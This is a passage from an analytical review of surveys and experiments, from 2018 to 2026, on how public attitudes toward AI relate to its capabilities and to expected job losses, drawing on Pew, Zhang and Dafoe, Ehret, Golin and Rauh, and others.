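| Programming experience | 58% | No programming experience | 31% |
| Men | 47% | Women | 35% |

Zhang and Dafoe suggested that less enthusiastic groups might be more vulnerable to automation. They cited an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which found that women and people with low incomes or little education held jobs at higher risk. The explanation is plausible, but some of their other results don't fit it well. In a regression that held the other characteristics fixed, having a job made no detectable difference to support. People aged 54 to 72, many of them retired or close to it, were less supportive than people under 38, who had much longer working lives ahead. Programming experience had the largest effect, raising support by 0.30 standard deviations. Programmers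 may have thought more highly of AI's abilities, feared less for their jobs, or been more interested in computers.

The survey also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does today. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of this by 2028 and an 88% chance by 2068. In a 2016 survey that used a stricter definition, AI researchers gave a 50% chance by 2061.

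The public was less keen on this kind of AI, with 31% in favor of developing it and 27% against. A third (34%) expected it to harm humanity on balance, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad and possibly lead to human extinction, while 26% expected it to do good. The expected outcome had a correlation of 0.69 with support, so it accounted statistically for almost half of the variation in support (0.69² ≈ 0.48). The correlation is strong, but "good for humanity" is nearly a restatement of "worth developing". Zhang and Dafoe give no equivalent correlation between support and how soon people expected the machines to arrive, so the 0.69 doesn't show that consequences mattered more than capability.

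### Job loss among other concerns

Respondents also rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage problems with AI. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to the report, gives the averages for 13 problems on a scale from 0 to 3. Protecting data privacy came first (2.62), and unemployment caused by technology came twelfth (2.50). In La Porte and Metlay's 1972 California survey, by contrast, employment ranked first of seven considerations.

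Job loss ranked low in importance, but only 0.15 points separated the highest of the 13 averages from the lowest, and people thought nearly everything on the list important. Job loss ranked fifth for how likely it was to affect many Americans within ten years, at 62%. Zhang and Dafoe also note that the news media were widely covering privacy, surveillance and online manipulation at the time. Still, the list shows that people were thinking about more than the economic consequences.

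No organisation won much trust to develop AI in the public interest. Half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military, and 44% in technology companies in general. For managing the technology, the shares were 41% for technology companies and 26% for the federal government.

Facebook was the least trusted of all the organisations, and more than four in ten respondents had no confidence in it. Its average score for developing AI was 0.85 out of 3, compared with 1.34 for Google. The gap more likely reflects how Facebook had treated its users than a belief that its engineers were much worse than Google's, since another 2018 poll found that fewer Americans trusted Facebook than Google to protect their information. If so, people's confidence in an AI developer depended partly on what they expected it to do with the technology.

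### Why the polls could not separate the two judgements

In one experiment, Zhang and Dafoe asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. They randomly assigned respondents to think 10, 20 or 50 years ahead, or to answer with no date given. Answers did not differ significantly between the groups, even though people expected machines to be far more capable in 50 years than in 10. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people may expect disruption at first and adaptation later. But about a quarter of respondents answered "don't know", and the experiment varied only the date, without telling anyone how capable AI would be. It also measured expectations about jobs, not support for AI.

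Pew's job scenario could not separate reactions to machines' capability from reactions to the threat to employment, because every respondent read that machines might do most human jobs. To separate them, Pew would have had to vary the two independently, as researchers do in a conjoint experiment.

A single survey also could not show whether opinion changed as AI improved. Zhang and Dafoe's question about jobs extended the National Science Foundation's series, and the share expecting more jobs to be created than lost was 12 points lower than in 2003. But the share disagreeing was about the same, and "don't know" answers had risen by 18 points. The new question also mentioned AI instead of computers, and respondents answered it online instead of by telephone, so people may not have changed their minds. Pew did not begin its regular series on concern about AI until 2021. By then, other researchers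 had started to run experiments on the threat of automation.

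## Experiments on job loss and AI policy, 2019 to 2024

In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) reports a conjoint experiment that varied AI's effects on employment separately from its ethical features. The 932 participants, surveyed in 2019 in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China, each looked at five pairs of algorithms (Ehret's shorthand for AI systems of all kinds) and chose which one in each pair to prohibit.

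A computer set seven features of each algorithm at random. Two were economic: how much it raised the risk of unemployment and whether it created new jobs. The others were how it handled personal data, whether it discriminated, how easy it was to understand, its field of use, and whether it chose between things or between humans and things. At the highest level of unemployment risk, respondents read that they and people like them faced a significant risk of losing their jobs to automation.

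The table gives the main average marginal component effects (AMCEs), in percentage points. A positive figure means that the feature made prohibition more likely.

| | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High unemployment risk | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| New jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Takes data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

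India's unemployment figure is for a "somewhat high" risk. The figures for data in Chile and for discrimination in China and India are too small to distinguish from zero.

In all five countries, people were more likely to prohibit an algorithm that threatened jobs and less likely to prohibit one that created them. In Germany, high unemployment risk raised the likelihood of prohibition by 15 percentage points and new jobs lowered it by 13, so an algorithm with both effects was about 2 points more likely to be prohibited than one with neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same calculation makes an algorithm with both effects 3 points less likely to be prohibited in Britain and 6 points less likely in China.

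The unemployment in these descriptions would have affected people like the respondent, while the new jobs would have gone to society as a whole. Germans therefore gave a gain for others almost as much weight as a threat to themselves, although some may have hoped to get one of the new jobs. The skills required in respondents' own occupations made no difference to how they reacted to the unemployment or the new jobs. Both results suggest people were considering more than their own jobs.

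### Ethical failings and economic benefits

Economic benefits did not make up for serious ethical failings in Germany or Britain. In Germany, taking data without consent and discriminating added a combined 39 percentage points to the probability of prohibition, and new jobs reduced it by only 13, for a net increase of 26. In Britain, the two failings added 14 and 10 points, and new jobs reduced the probability by 14, for a net increase of 10.

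Ehret made a fuller version of this calculation. In the worst case, the algorithm also made judgements between humans and money, and nobody could understand it. Even when this algorithm created jobs and threatened none, the predicted rate of prohibition was above average in Germany and, less certainly, in Britain. In the opposite case, the algorithm had no ethical failings but brought a high risk of unemployment and no new jobs. Germans were less likely than average to prohibit it, and people in the other four countries were about as likely as average.

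These predictions come from a regression that adds up the separate effects of the features. They show that ethical failings outweighed the economic benefits on offer, but they don't show that respondents had a principled objection, which would persist however large the benefits were. Ehret's respondents may just have thought that a few new jobs were not enough to make up for losing their privacy.

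If attitudes toward AI depend on its consequences, those consequences must therefore include discrimination and loss of control over one's data, as well as economic effects. In China and India, where these ethical features mattered less, even an ethically sound algorithm was prohibited less often than average only if it both created jobs and posed little risk of unemployment. Ehret suggests that people in richer countries give more weight to ethics, but five countries are too few to test this, especially as the respondents came from different kinds of panel.

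The samples were also small, averaging 186 people per country, and all came from opt-in panels. The Indian respondents were mostly urban and educated, and only 30% were women. Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in every pair, so their choices can't show how many wanted to prohibit any. But Ehret also asked them to rate their approval of each algorithm, and the results were similar.

No feature described how well the algorithm worked, which is the experiment's main limitation for comparing capability with consequences. Discrimination comes closest, since a program that turns down reliable borrowers because of their surnames is making mistakes, but the experiment didn't compare an accurate system with an error-prone one. It shows that effects on employment matter to people when ethical features are held fixed, but can't show that they matter more than performance.

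### Costs, benefits and fairness

Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, tested the effect of telling people about the benefits of automation as well as the drawbacks. In March 2022 they recruited about 8,000 adults in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States through an online survey company. All of them read that a manufacturer had decided to introduce a "new computer-based productivity-improving technology", but they read different accounts of what would follow.

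One group read only about the harms, in a prediction by an employee with 20 years at the company that the change would be devastating, putting up to 150 people out of work and lowering wages for the rest. A second group read that production costs would fall, that prices might fall too, and that some jobs would disappear while others were created. The third and largest group saw four tables with randomly chosen figures for the product's price and for the numbers and wages of high-skilled and low-skilled workers. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the company's decision was fair.

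| What respondents read | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| Costs only | 3.23 |
| Costs and benefits, without figures | 3.68 |
| Costs and benefits, with figures | 3.37 |

Respondents thought automation was fairer when they were told about its benefits, but the effect was smaller when they saw figures. On average, the tables they saw showed prices falling by 21%, 67 high-skilled jobs being created and 100 low-skilled jobs being lost. Low-skilled workers who kept their jobs had their pay cut by a quarter. Respondents who were told only that there would be gains and losses had probably imagined a more favorable balance between them.

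Respondents were most sensitive to prices. The average fairness rating was 3.52 when the product's price halved and 3.19 when it stayed the same. Job numbers and wage cuts also affected fairness ratings, but wage increases did not, nor did the firm's product (cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines). When Magistro and colleagues combined the best values for prices and for both kinds of jobs, fairness averaged 3.60, compared with 3.09 for the worst values. As in the earlier hospital example, the ranking of features depends partly on the range the researchers chose for each, and a 50% price cut is large.

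This experiment supports the claim that attitudes follow consequences, because respondents' judgements changed while the description of the technology stayed the same. The support is limited, though, because a technology that halves the price of a car may also sound more capable than one that doesn't. Respondents also judged the fairness of one firm's decision, which is different from giving a general opinion of AI. Only the first group read a worker's prediction of devastation, so part of the gap between the first two groups may come from the tone of the text.

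The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the costs-only text lowered people's opinion or the balanced text raised it. In *Automation and AI Research Project*, their plan for the study, Magistro and colleagues had planned to use the vague account of costs and benefits as the control.

After reading the texts, respondents gave their views on eight policies, including social spending, a basic income, job guarantees, retraining, limits on trade and immigration, and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. None of the texts changed support for any policy. In the appendix to Magistro and colleagues, the largest difference from the costs-only group is less than 0.07 on the five-point scale. Retraining was the most popular policy in every group, and limits on trade and skilled immigration were the least popular. These results are consistent with those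 on fairness, since someone can think that a firm was right to automate and still want the government to retrain the workers who lost out.

The researchers also found no sign that people with less education or in jobs more exposed to automation reacted differently to the texts. Like Ehret's result on skills, this fits better with people being concerned about society than about themselves.

### Telling workers their own risk

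People may be unmoved by a story about somebody else's factory because they don't expect the same thing to happen to them. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, instead gave workers information about their own occupations. In March and April 2022 they asked 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54, all working or looking for work, how likely they were to lose their job or fail to find one because of automation within ten years. The average answer was about 35%.

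Half of the workers then saw an estimate for their occupation next to their own guess. Some read that it came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and others that it reflected the opinion of people in similar jobs. The number in both cases was the average guess of workers in that occupation in a May 2020 survey.

Golin and Rauh used the gap between the estimate and each worker's own guess to measure how people responded, because the same estimate could be good or bad news. An estimate of 60% would be 40 points worse than expected for a cashier who had guessed 20%, but 30 points better for one who had guessed 90%.

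Workers who received bad news wanted more redistribution. An estimate 100 points above a worker's own guess raised an index of support for redistribution by 0.22 standard deviations. Among workers whose estimate was at least 50 points above their guess, the preferred average income tax rate rose by 4 percentage points, the preferred basic income roughly doubled, and the stated likelihood of joining a union rose by 9 points. Good news had no consistent effect on the index. Neither kind of news changed workers' intentions to retrain or switch occupations.

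The experiment also shows that an ordinary survey can be misleading on this question. Among workers who saw no estimate, those who put their risk of losing their job to automation at 0% wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those who put it at 100% wanted about a third, a gap of at least 18 points. Seeing an estimate 100 points worse than expected raised the preferred rate by only 1.9 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because workers may not have fully believed the estimates, but much of the gap in the survey probably reflects other differences between fearful and confident workers.

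These results are good evidence that expected job loss can change people's views on taxes and benefits. They are weaker evidence about attitudes toward AI, because a worker can want a higher basic income without thinking less of the technology.

### Telling people what economists have found

In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) report an experiment intended to reassure people. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany. More than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and almost 90% expected the effects to be unequal across social groups. Just over a quarter were at least somewhat worried about losing their own job within five years. This personal worry was almost unrelated to the expectation of higher unemployment (correlation below 0.1).

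One randomly chosen group read that digital technologies do not necessarily reduce employment, with supporting evidence from a study of industrial robots in 17 countries. Another group read that, according to the same study, more qualified workers had displaced less qualified ones. A control group read neither.

The first message reduced concern about rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations. The second had little effect, probably because most people already believed it. On average, neither message changed respondents' policy views, their willingness to retrain, or how much they would give to charity if they won a $1,000 prize draw. A follow-up survey of the American respondents four weeks later was inconclusive about whether the first message's effect had lasted.

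The average effect on policy views combined changes in opposite directions. Before the experiment, Arntz and colleagues asked participants whether technological progress would raise or lower the value of human work. After the reassuring message, people who expected it to rise wanted less government intervention, people who expected no change wanted slightly more, and people who expected it to fall did not change their views. The researchers suggest that some people had thought the problem too big for governments to solve, and wanted more help once it seemed manageable.

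The survey also asked how desirable digitalization was overall, and the answers are further evidence against the idea that attitudes follow expected job losses. The reassuring message reduced fear of unemployment among pessimists and people with neutral views, but it made digitalization seem more desirable only to optimists, whose fear of unemployment had not changed.

However, the experiment may have been too small to show whether reducing concern about unemployment makes people see digitalization as more desirable. If each standard deviation of concern made digitalization half a standard deviation less desirable, reducing concern by 0.15 standard deviations would make it 0.075 standard deviations more desirable. With about 1,300 people in each group, the researchers would have had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect of that size, and a lower chance among pessimists alone.

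### Experiments that found no effect on policy views

Several researchers found that warnings about automation had little or no effect on policy preferences. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three experiments by Baobao Zhang, the co-author of the 2018 survey on AI. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people also kept their views on immigration and trade after seeing evidence that automation was a much greater risk to jobs. Zhang later helped run an experiment on AI timelines. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that forecasts of earlier disruption also left views on government support largely unchanged.

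*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) reports an experiment with 2,977 Americans in August and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Participants read a news-style article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workers. Some read that machines would replace the workers, while the control group was not told the cause. Learning that automation was the cause did not increase support for retraining, financial help, taxes on firms, regulation, tariffs or limits on immigration.

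Ladreit found two likely reasons. People who read that machines were the cause were more likely to think firms are justified in automating. They also became more worried about American jobs in general, but not about their own occupation.

Ladreit tested whether layoffs caused by machines provoke a stronger reaction than layoffs with no stated cause, and found that they did not. This null result is little evidence about whether people care about job loss, because everyone in the experiment read about job loss. If anything, it fits the claim that people respond to consequences and not to the technology behind them, but the experiment can't confirm this without a comparison group that didn't read about layoffs.

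### Why the results differ

Ehret's respondents reacted clearly to the threat of unemployment, while Zhang's and Ladreit's apparently did not, perhaps because the researchers asked about different policies. Ehret asked which algorithm to prohibit, and the others asked mainly about welfare, retraining, trade and immigration. A worker who fears replacement might prefer a ban on the technology to benefits after losing the job.

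Evidence from Spain supports this. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021) found that most Spanish workers thought new technology at work had positive effects. The worried minority were not much more likely to want compensation, but they wanted to slow technological change. Ladreit also cites an American experiment by Nicole Wu in which a story about automation did not change average support for limiting trade or immigration, but increased support for restricting companies' use of new technology.

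This explanation doesn't account for all the results. A tax on companies that replace workers with machines would discourage automation, yet support for it did not change in Magistro and colleagues' experiment. Golin and Rauh, however, found changes in support for redistribution.

Some policies also had little room to gain support. In Ladreit's control group, nearly 75% already favored retraining and financial help for displaced workers. Many people have held their opinions on immigration and taxes for years, so one short article is unlikely to change them. By contrast, respondents in Ehret's experiment had no settled opinions about the imaginary algorithms and had to choose between them using only a few listed features, including unemployment. A conjoint experiment can therefore show what people take into account without showing that news of job losses would change their general opinion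 of AI.

The choice of comparison group also matters. Magistro and colleagues point out that some researchers compare automation with a story in which no one loses a job, while others compare it with layoffs from another cause, such as offshoring. Ehret compared a high risk of unemployment with no risk, the widest contrast and the one most likely to produce an effect.

Averages can also hide real changes. The estimates in Golin and Rauh's experiment were on average only 2.4 points worse than workers' own guesses, because good and bad news almost balanced. Comparing everyone who saw an estimate with everyone who did not would have shown a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations in support for redistribution, which most researchers would report as no effect. The effect became clear only when Golin and Rauh accounted for what each worker had expected. Other experiments that gave people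 information without first asking what they believed could have missed effects in the same way.

Some of the remaining disagreement may depend on whether people worry about themselves or about society. Ladreit's article made people more worried about the country but not about themselves, and didn't change their policy views. Golin and Rauh gave workers a number for their own occupation, and those who got very bad news changed their views. However, Zhang also told people about their own chances of losing their jobs, according to Ladreit, and found no change in policy preferences.

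Wu (2021), in *Misattributed Blame*, used a 2016 national survey to show that American workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and favor limits on immigration. She argues that people blame foreigners for harm caused by automation. If so, automation could affect politics without making people hostile to technology. Ladreit found some support for her argument among people who said they had lost a job to robots or foreign competition. In the control group, these people were more likely than others to support tariffs and limits on immigration, but the difference disappeared among those who read that machines had caused the layoffs.

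Few of these researchers let people try the automation they described. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Using it made people more positive about the technology. They also expressed more support for progressive social policy, even though they felt no greater threat to their own jobs. The rise in positive attitudes favors the view that people like AI more when they see what it can do, although trying a useful tool also shows them a benefit.

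## Rising use and rising concern after ChatGPT, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use without training, in late November 2022. Over the next three and a half years, AI became far more capable and many more people used it. If people liked AI more as it became more capable, American opinion of it should have improved.

Pew has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows their answers (Pew Research Center, 2026). The last column gives the share of adults who said in other Pew surveys that they used ChatGPT (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

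| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

In 2021, about two people were mainly concerned about AI for every one who was mainly excited. By June 2026, the ratio was nearly six to one. Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share who were mainly concerned rose by 14 percentage points. Since then, that share has changed by no more than 2 points, about as much as chance alone could produce, while the share using ChatGPT has more than doubled.

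Pew changed the wording of both questions. In 2021 it gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and in 2026 it began asking about ChatGPT alongside other chatbots. Neither change affects the jump in concern, because Pew used the same wording for the concern question in December 2022 and August 2023.

AI improved much more in the three years after August 2023 than in the eight months before, yet concern rose during those eight months and then stopped rising. This is hard to reconcile with any simple theory that people like AI more, or fear it more, as it becomes more capable.

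McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Concern about AI rose by only one point over the same two years, which fits poorly with the claim that attitudes follow consequences.

But the overall figure hides opposite movements in different age groups:

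| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

The four age groups rank in the same order by change in expected job losses and by change in concern, with people under 30 at the top and those aged 50 to 64 at the bottom. The claim about consequences predicts this, but four groups are too few to prove much, since two unrelated rankings of four items match one time in 24. People aged 50 to 64 also became less concerned even though they expected slightly more job losses. Young adults have complaints about AI besides job losses, and McClain and Park note that they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

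### Why the timing does not reveal the cause

During the eight months in which concern jumped, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4. Researchers and executives also signed an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems, and Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI. Concern could have risen because people saw what AI could do, expected it to eliminate jobs, were alarmed by the news, or distrusted the companies involved. Concerned Americans named job loss as one of their top reasons in 2021, but that was before the jump.

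Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 33% of people had heard a lot about AI in August 2023, up 7 points from December 2022. Over the same period, concern rose by 16 points in this group, to 47%, and by 19 points among those who had heard a little, to 58%.

Greater awareness alone can't explain these figures, because in both surveys people who had heard a lot were less concerned than those who had heard a little. If 7% of adults had moved from having heard a little to having heard a lot, and each group had kept its December level of concern, national concern would have fallen by about half a percentage point (0.07 × 8). People at the same level of awareness had changed their minds, perhaps because what they were hearing had changed.

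In August 2024, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and The Next Web (2026) reports the same figure for Pew's February 2026 survey. Distrust therefore stayed level, as did concern, but both figures date from after the jump in concern and can't show whether distrust helped cause it.

A comparison between countries avoids some of these problems, since people in many countries can use the same chatbots. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. AI's capabilities alone therefore don't determine how concerned people are. But countries also differ in news coverage, job security, trust in government and how much people know about AI.

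### How much the wording matters

The ratio of nearly six to one depends heavily on how Pew asks the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five probability-based American surveys from 2026. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in June. In a Gallup survey that also offered one, 9% were positive, the same share as in Pew's. But when Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good, a ratio of 1.6 to one.

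The negative shares in the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys are only 3 points apart, while the positive shares are 25 points apart. If the same people had answered both questions, most of Pew's middle group would have had to say that AI does more good than harm. This comparison is rough because the surveys took place in different months and used different methods. The questions also measure different things, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still be more concerned than excited about it.

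However, more people were negative than positive in all five surveys. Strong feelings were mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey in October 2026, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. In Pew's June survey, concern far outweighed excitement among both Democrats and Republicans. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

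American opinion of AI was less negative in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe found that supporters of developing AI outnumbered opponents by almost two to one. They asked about developing AI rather than its growing use, so the size of the change is uncertain.

### Experts and the public

People who work on AI know more about what it can do than the general public does, and they like it much more. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares Pew's 2024 surveys of a probability sample of 5,410 adults and of 1,013 experts who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public.

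Pew asked both groups whether AI at that time would do better at each of eight tasks than people whose job it was to do them. It also asked whether AI would have a positive effect on each of ten areas of American life over the next 20 years.

| AI would do better today | Experts | Public | AI's effect will be positive | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving someone | 51% | 19% | How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
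| Customer service | 42% | 19% | The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Loan decisions | 41% | 19% | Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Medical diagnosis | 41% | 26% | School education | 61% | 24% |
| Writing a news story | 33% | 19% | Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| Parole decisions | 20% | 10% | The environment | 36% | 20% |
| Hiring decisions | 19% | 11% | Criminal justice | 32% | 18% |
| Writing a song | 16% | 14% | Personal relationships | 21% | 8% |
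| | | | News | 18% | 10% |
| | | | Elections | 11% | 9% |

The average gap is about 16 points for the eight tasks and 26 points for the ten areas of life, so the two groups disagreed more about consequences than about capability.

The public and the experts were about equally likely to think AI would do worse than people, at about 42% of each group averaged over the eight tasks. The public chose "better" less often mainly because more of them were unsure (23%, compared with 8% of experts). The public was also more likely to expect AI to think on its own within 20 years, with 40% calling this extremely or very likely, compared with 25% of experts.

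There are two reasons for caution. The questions about tasks concerned AI in 2024, while those about consequences concerned the next 20 years, and experts may have been more positive because they expected AI to improve more. The survey's widest gap, on productivity, is also hard to classify. Among experts, 74% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. Productivity is a consequence of using AI, but a person who doubts that it will rise may think that AI doesn't work very well.

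Pew asked experts and the public how AI would affect the number of jobs in ten occupations. On average, 45% of each group expected fewer jobs in a given occupation. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%), but less pessimistic about teachers and musicians. For the country as a whole, however, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of experts, while 19% of experts and 5% of the public expected an increase. Apparently, many experts but only a minority of the public thought that new jobs would make up for those lost.

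Among experts, 76% also thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right about themselves, since a machine-learning engineer has better prospects in an economy full of AI than a cashier does. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in their circumstances rather than a disagreement about the technology.

Opinion also differed among the experts, with 63% of the men and 36% of the women expecting AI to be good for the United States. Men and women who present their work at AI conferences presumably know about equally well what AI can do, although they may specialize in different areas. If so, that knowledge is not enough to make someone approve of AI.

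### Does using AI change people's minds?

Almost all of the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among users, 61% of experts called chatbots extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the public. Experience might therefore explain part of the gap in attitudes. But people who like AI are more likely to try it, and those who find it useful are more likely to keep using it, so a survey that finds frequent users more favorable doesn't show whether using AI improved their opinion.

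Age groups show the opposite pattern. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT in February 2026, against 28% of older adults. But 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. This doesn't show that using AI made young people negative, because they differ from older people in many other ways, including how much of their working life lies ahead.

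People can use chatbots and still worry about AI. Thirty percent of American adults said chatbots helped their productivity, or about six in ten of the 49% who used them, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. In the same survey, 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good.

The British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues separates the effect of using AI from the effect of already liking it. In July 2023 they randomly assigned 504 ChatGPT account holders to do three work tasks with the chatbot and 537 to do the same tasks without it. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated text. To encourage effort, the researchers promised a bonus to the best 10% of each group.

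People who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 points more likely to say that people like them would benefit from AI and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. On average, they were no more likely to expect to lose their job to a machine or to someone better with technology. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would instead make people more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs.

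This is good evidence that using AI can improve people's opinion of it, but the researchers did not vary how well the AI worked. Giving a third group a worse chatbot would have shown whether people were responding to the quality of the help or just to trying something unfamiliar.

Perceived job risk also differed by education, which the average did not show. Among people without a university degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 6% of those who did not use it. There was no clear change among graduates. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. But people without degrees also became more positive about AI, which suggests that people can become more afraid for their own jobs and still think better of the technology.

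### Why experience has not removed opposition

Using ChatGPT may improve people's opinion of AI even though American concern stayed level while use more than doubled. The effect in the British experiment is too small to have changed the national figures much. The share of American adults using ChatGPT rose by 26 points between 2023 and 2026. If each new user had become 10 points less likely to be mainly concerned, concern nationally would have fallen by 2.6 points (0.26 × 10). A small rise in concern for other reasons would have canceled this out.

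Even that calculation assumes the effect lasts, but Haslberger and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after the tasks. Their participants had already chosen to open ChatGPT accounts, although only 30% used it at least once a week, and men were overrepresented. People who have deliberately avoided chatbots might react differently. In its summary of the study, the University of St.Gallen cautions that ChatGPT was still new in workplaces in mid-2023 and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as companies adopt more powerful AI.

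A later analysis by the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, points in that direction. The center compares heavy and light users of AI and argues that familiarity "does not breed comfort" but makes the risk to employment feel more personal. Selection could explain this result too. A translator or programmer may use AI heavily because it is good at her work, which also gives her more reason to worry about her job.

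People with a lot of experience with AI also want it controlled. In the 2024 comparison, 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. In 2026, 61% to 65% of each age group thought AI was advancing too quickly, even though younger adults used chatbots much more (Pew Research Center, 2026). Experience may therefore make people somewhat more favorable to AI without removing their wish to limit it.

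## Experiments that change what people are told AI can do, 2023 to 2025

Polls can't separate the effect of improvements in AI on people's attitudes from the effects of everything else that changes at the same time. In an experiment, researchers can describe a more capable AI, or one that arrives sooner, and see whether people react differently.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast.

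Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were about job loss. They also gave their views on policies including a basic income, retraining, limits on automation and funding for AI research.

How soon AI will match human workers is a judgement about capability. All three groups given a date also read about job losses, so comparing these groups with each other comes close to testing the effect of capability alone. Comparing them with the control group mixes the effects of capability and consequences.

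In general, earlier dates did not make people more concerned about job loss, or more supportive of a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy views. UC Merced said in its press release that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs. This conflicts with the paper's abstract and with a later statement in the release that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss.

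That doesn't mean the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 forecast did. With about 610 people in each group, a difference from the control group has to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the 2060 text had raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.09, only the 2060 effect would have passed that threshold, even though the 0.04 gap between them could easily be due to chance.

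These results fit neither explanation of public opinion well. If people welcomed AI more as it improved, an earlier date should have reduced support for limiting automation. The groups that became more concerned about unemployment should have wanted more limits if fear of job losses turned people against AI. Neither happened, although opposite reactions could have canceled out. The experiment measured worry and policy views, which earlier experiments on automation had often failed to change, rather than general approval of AI.

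### Why the date made so little difference

Menon and Zhang suggest that participants found the 2060 forecast more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. In March 2024, people could reasonably have doubted that AI would replace nurses within two years. But Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible the forecasts seemed. Other surveys also suggest that Americans do not generally dismiss early dates. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, the median respondent thought it slightly more likely than not that machines would outperform people at almost all work by 2028.

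The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) collected predictions from economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and 401 members of the public. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), all four groups expected AI to advance substantially by 2030. But someone can expect this without believing that hospitals will replace their nurses with AI.

If many people already expected AI to take jobs soon, they may have learned nothing new from the forecasts. The same date could also be good news for some participants and bad news for others, and averaging their responses could hide both reactions, as it nearly did in Golin and Rauh's experiment.

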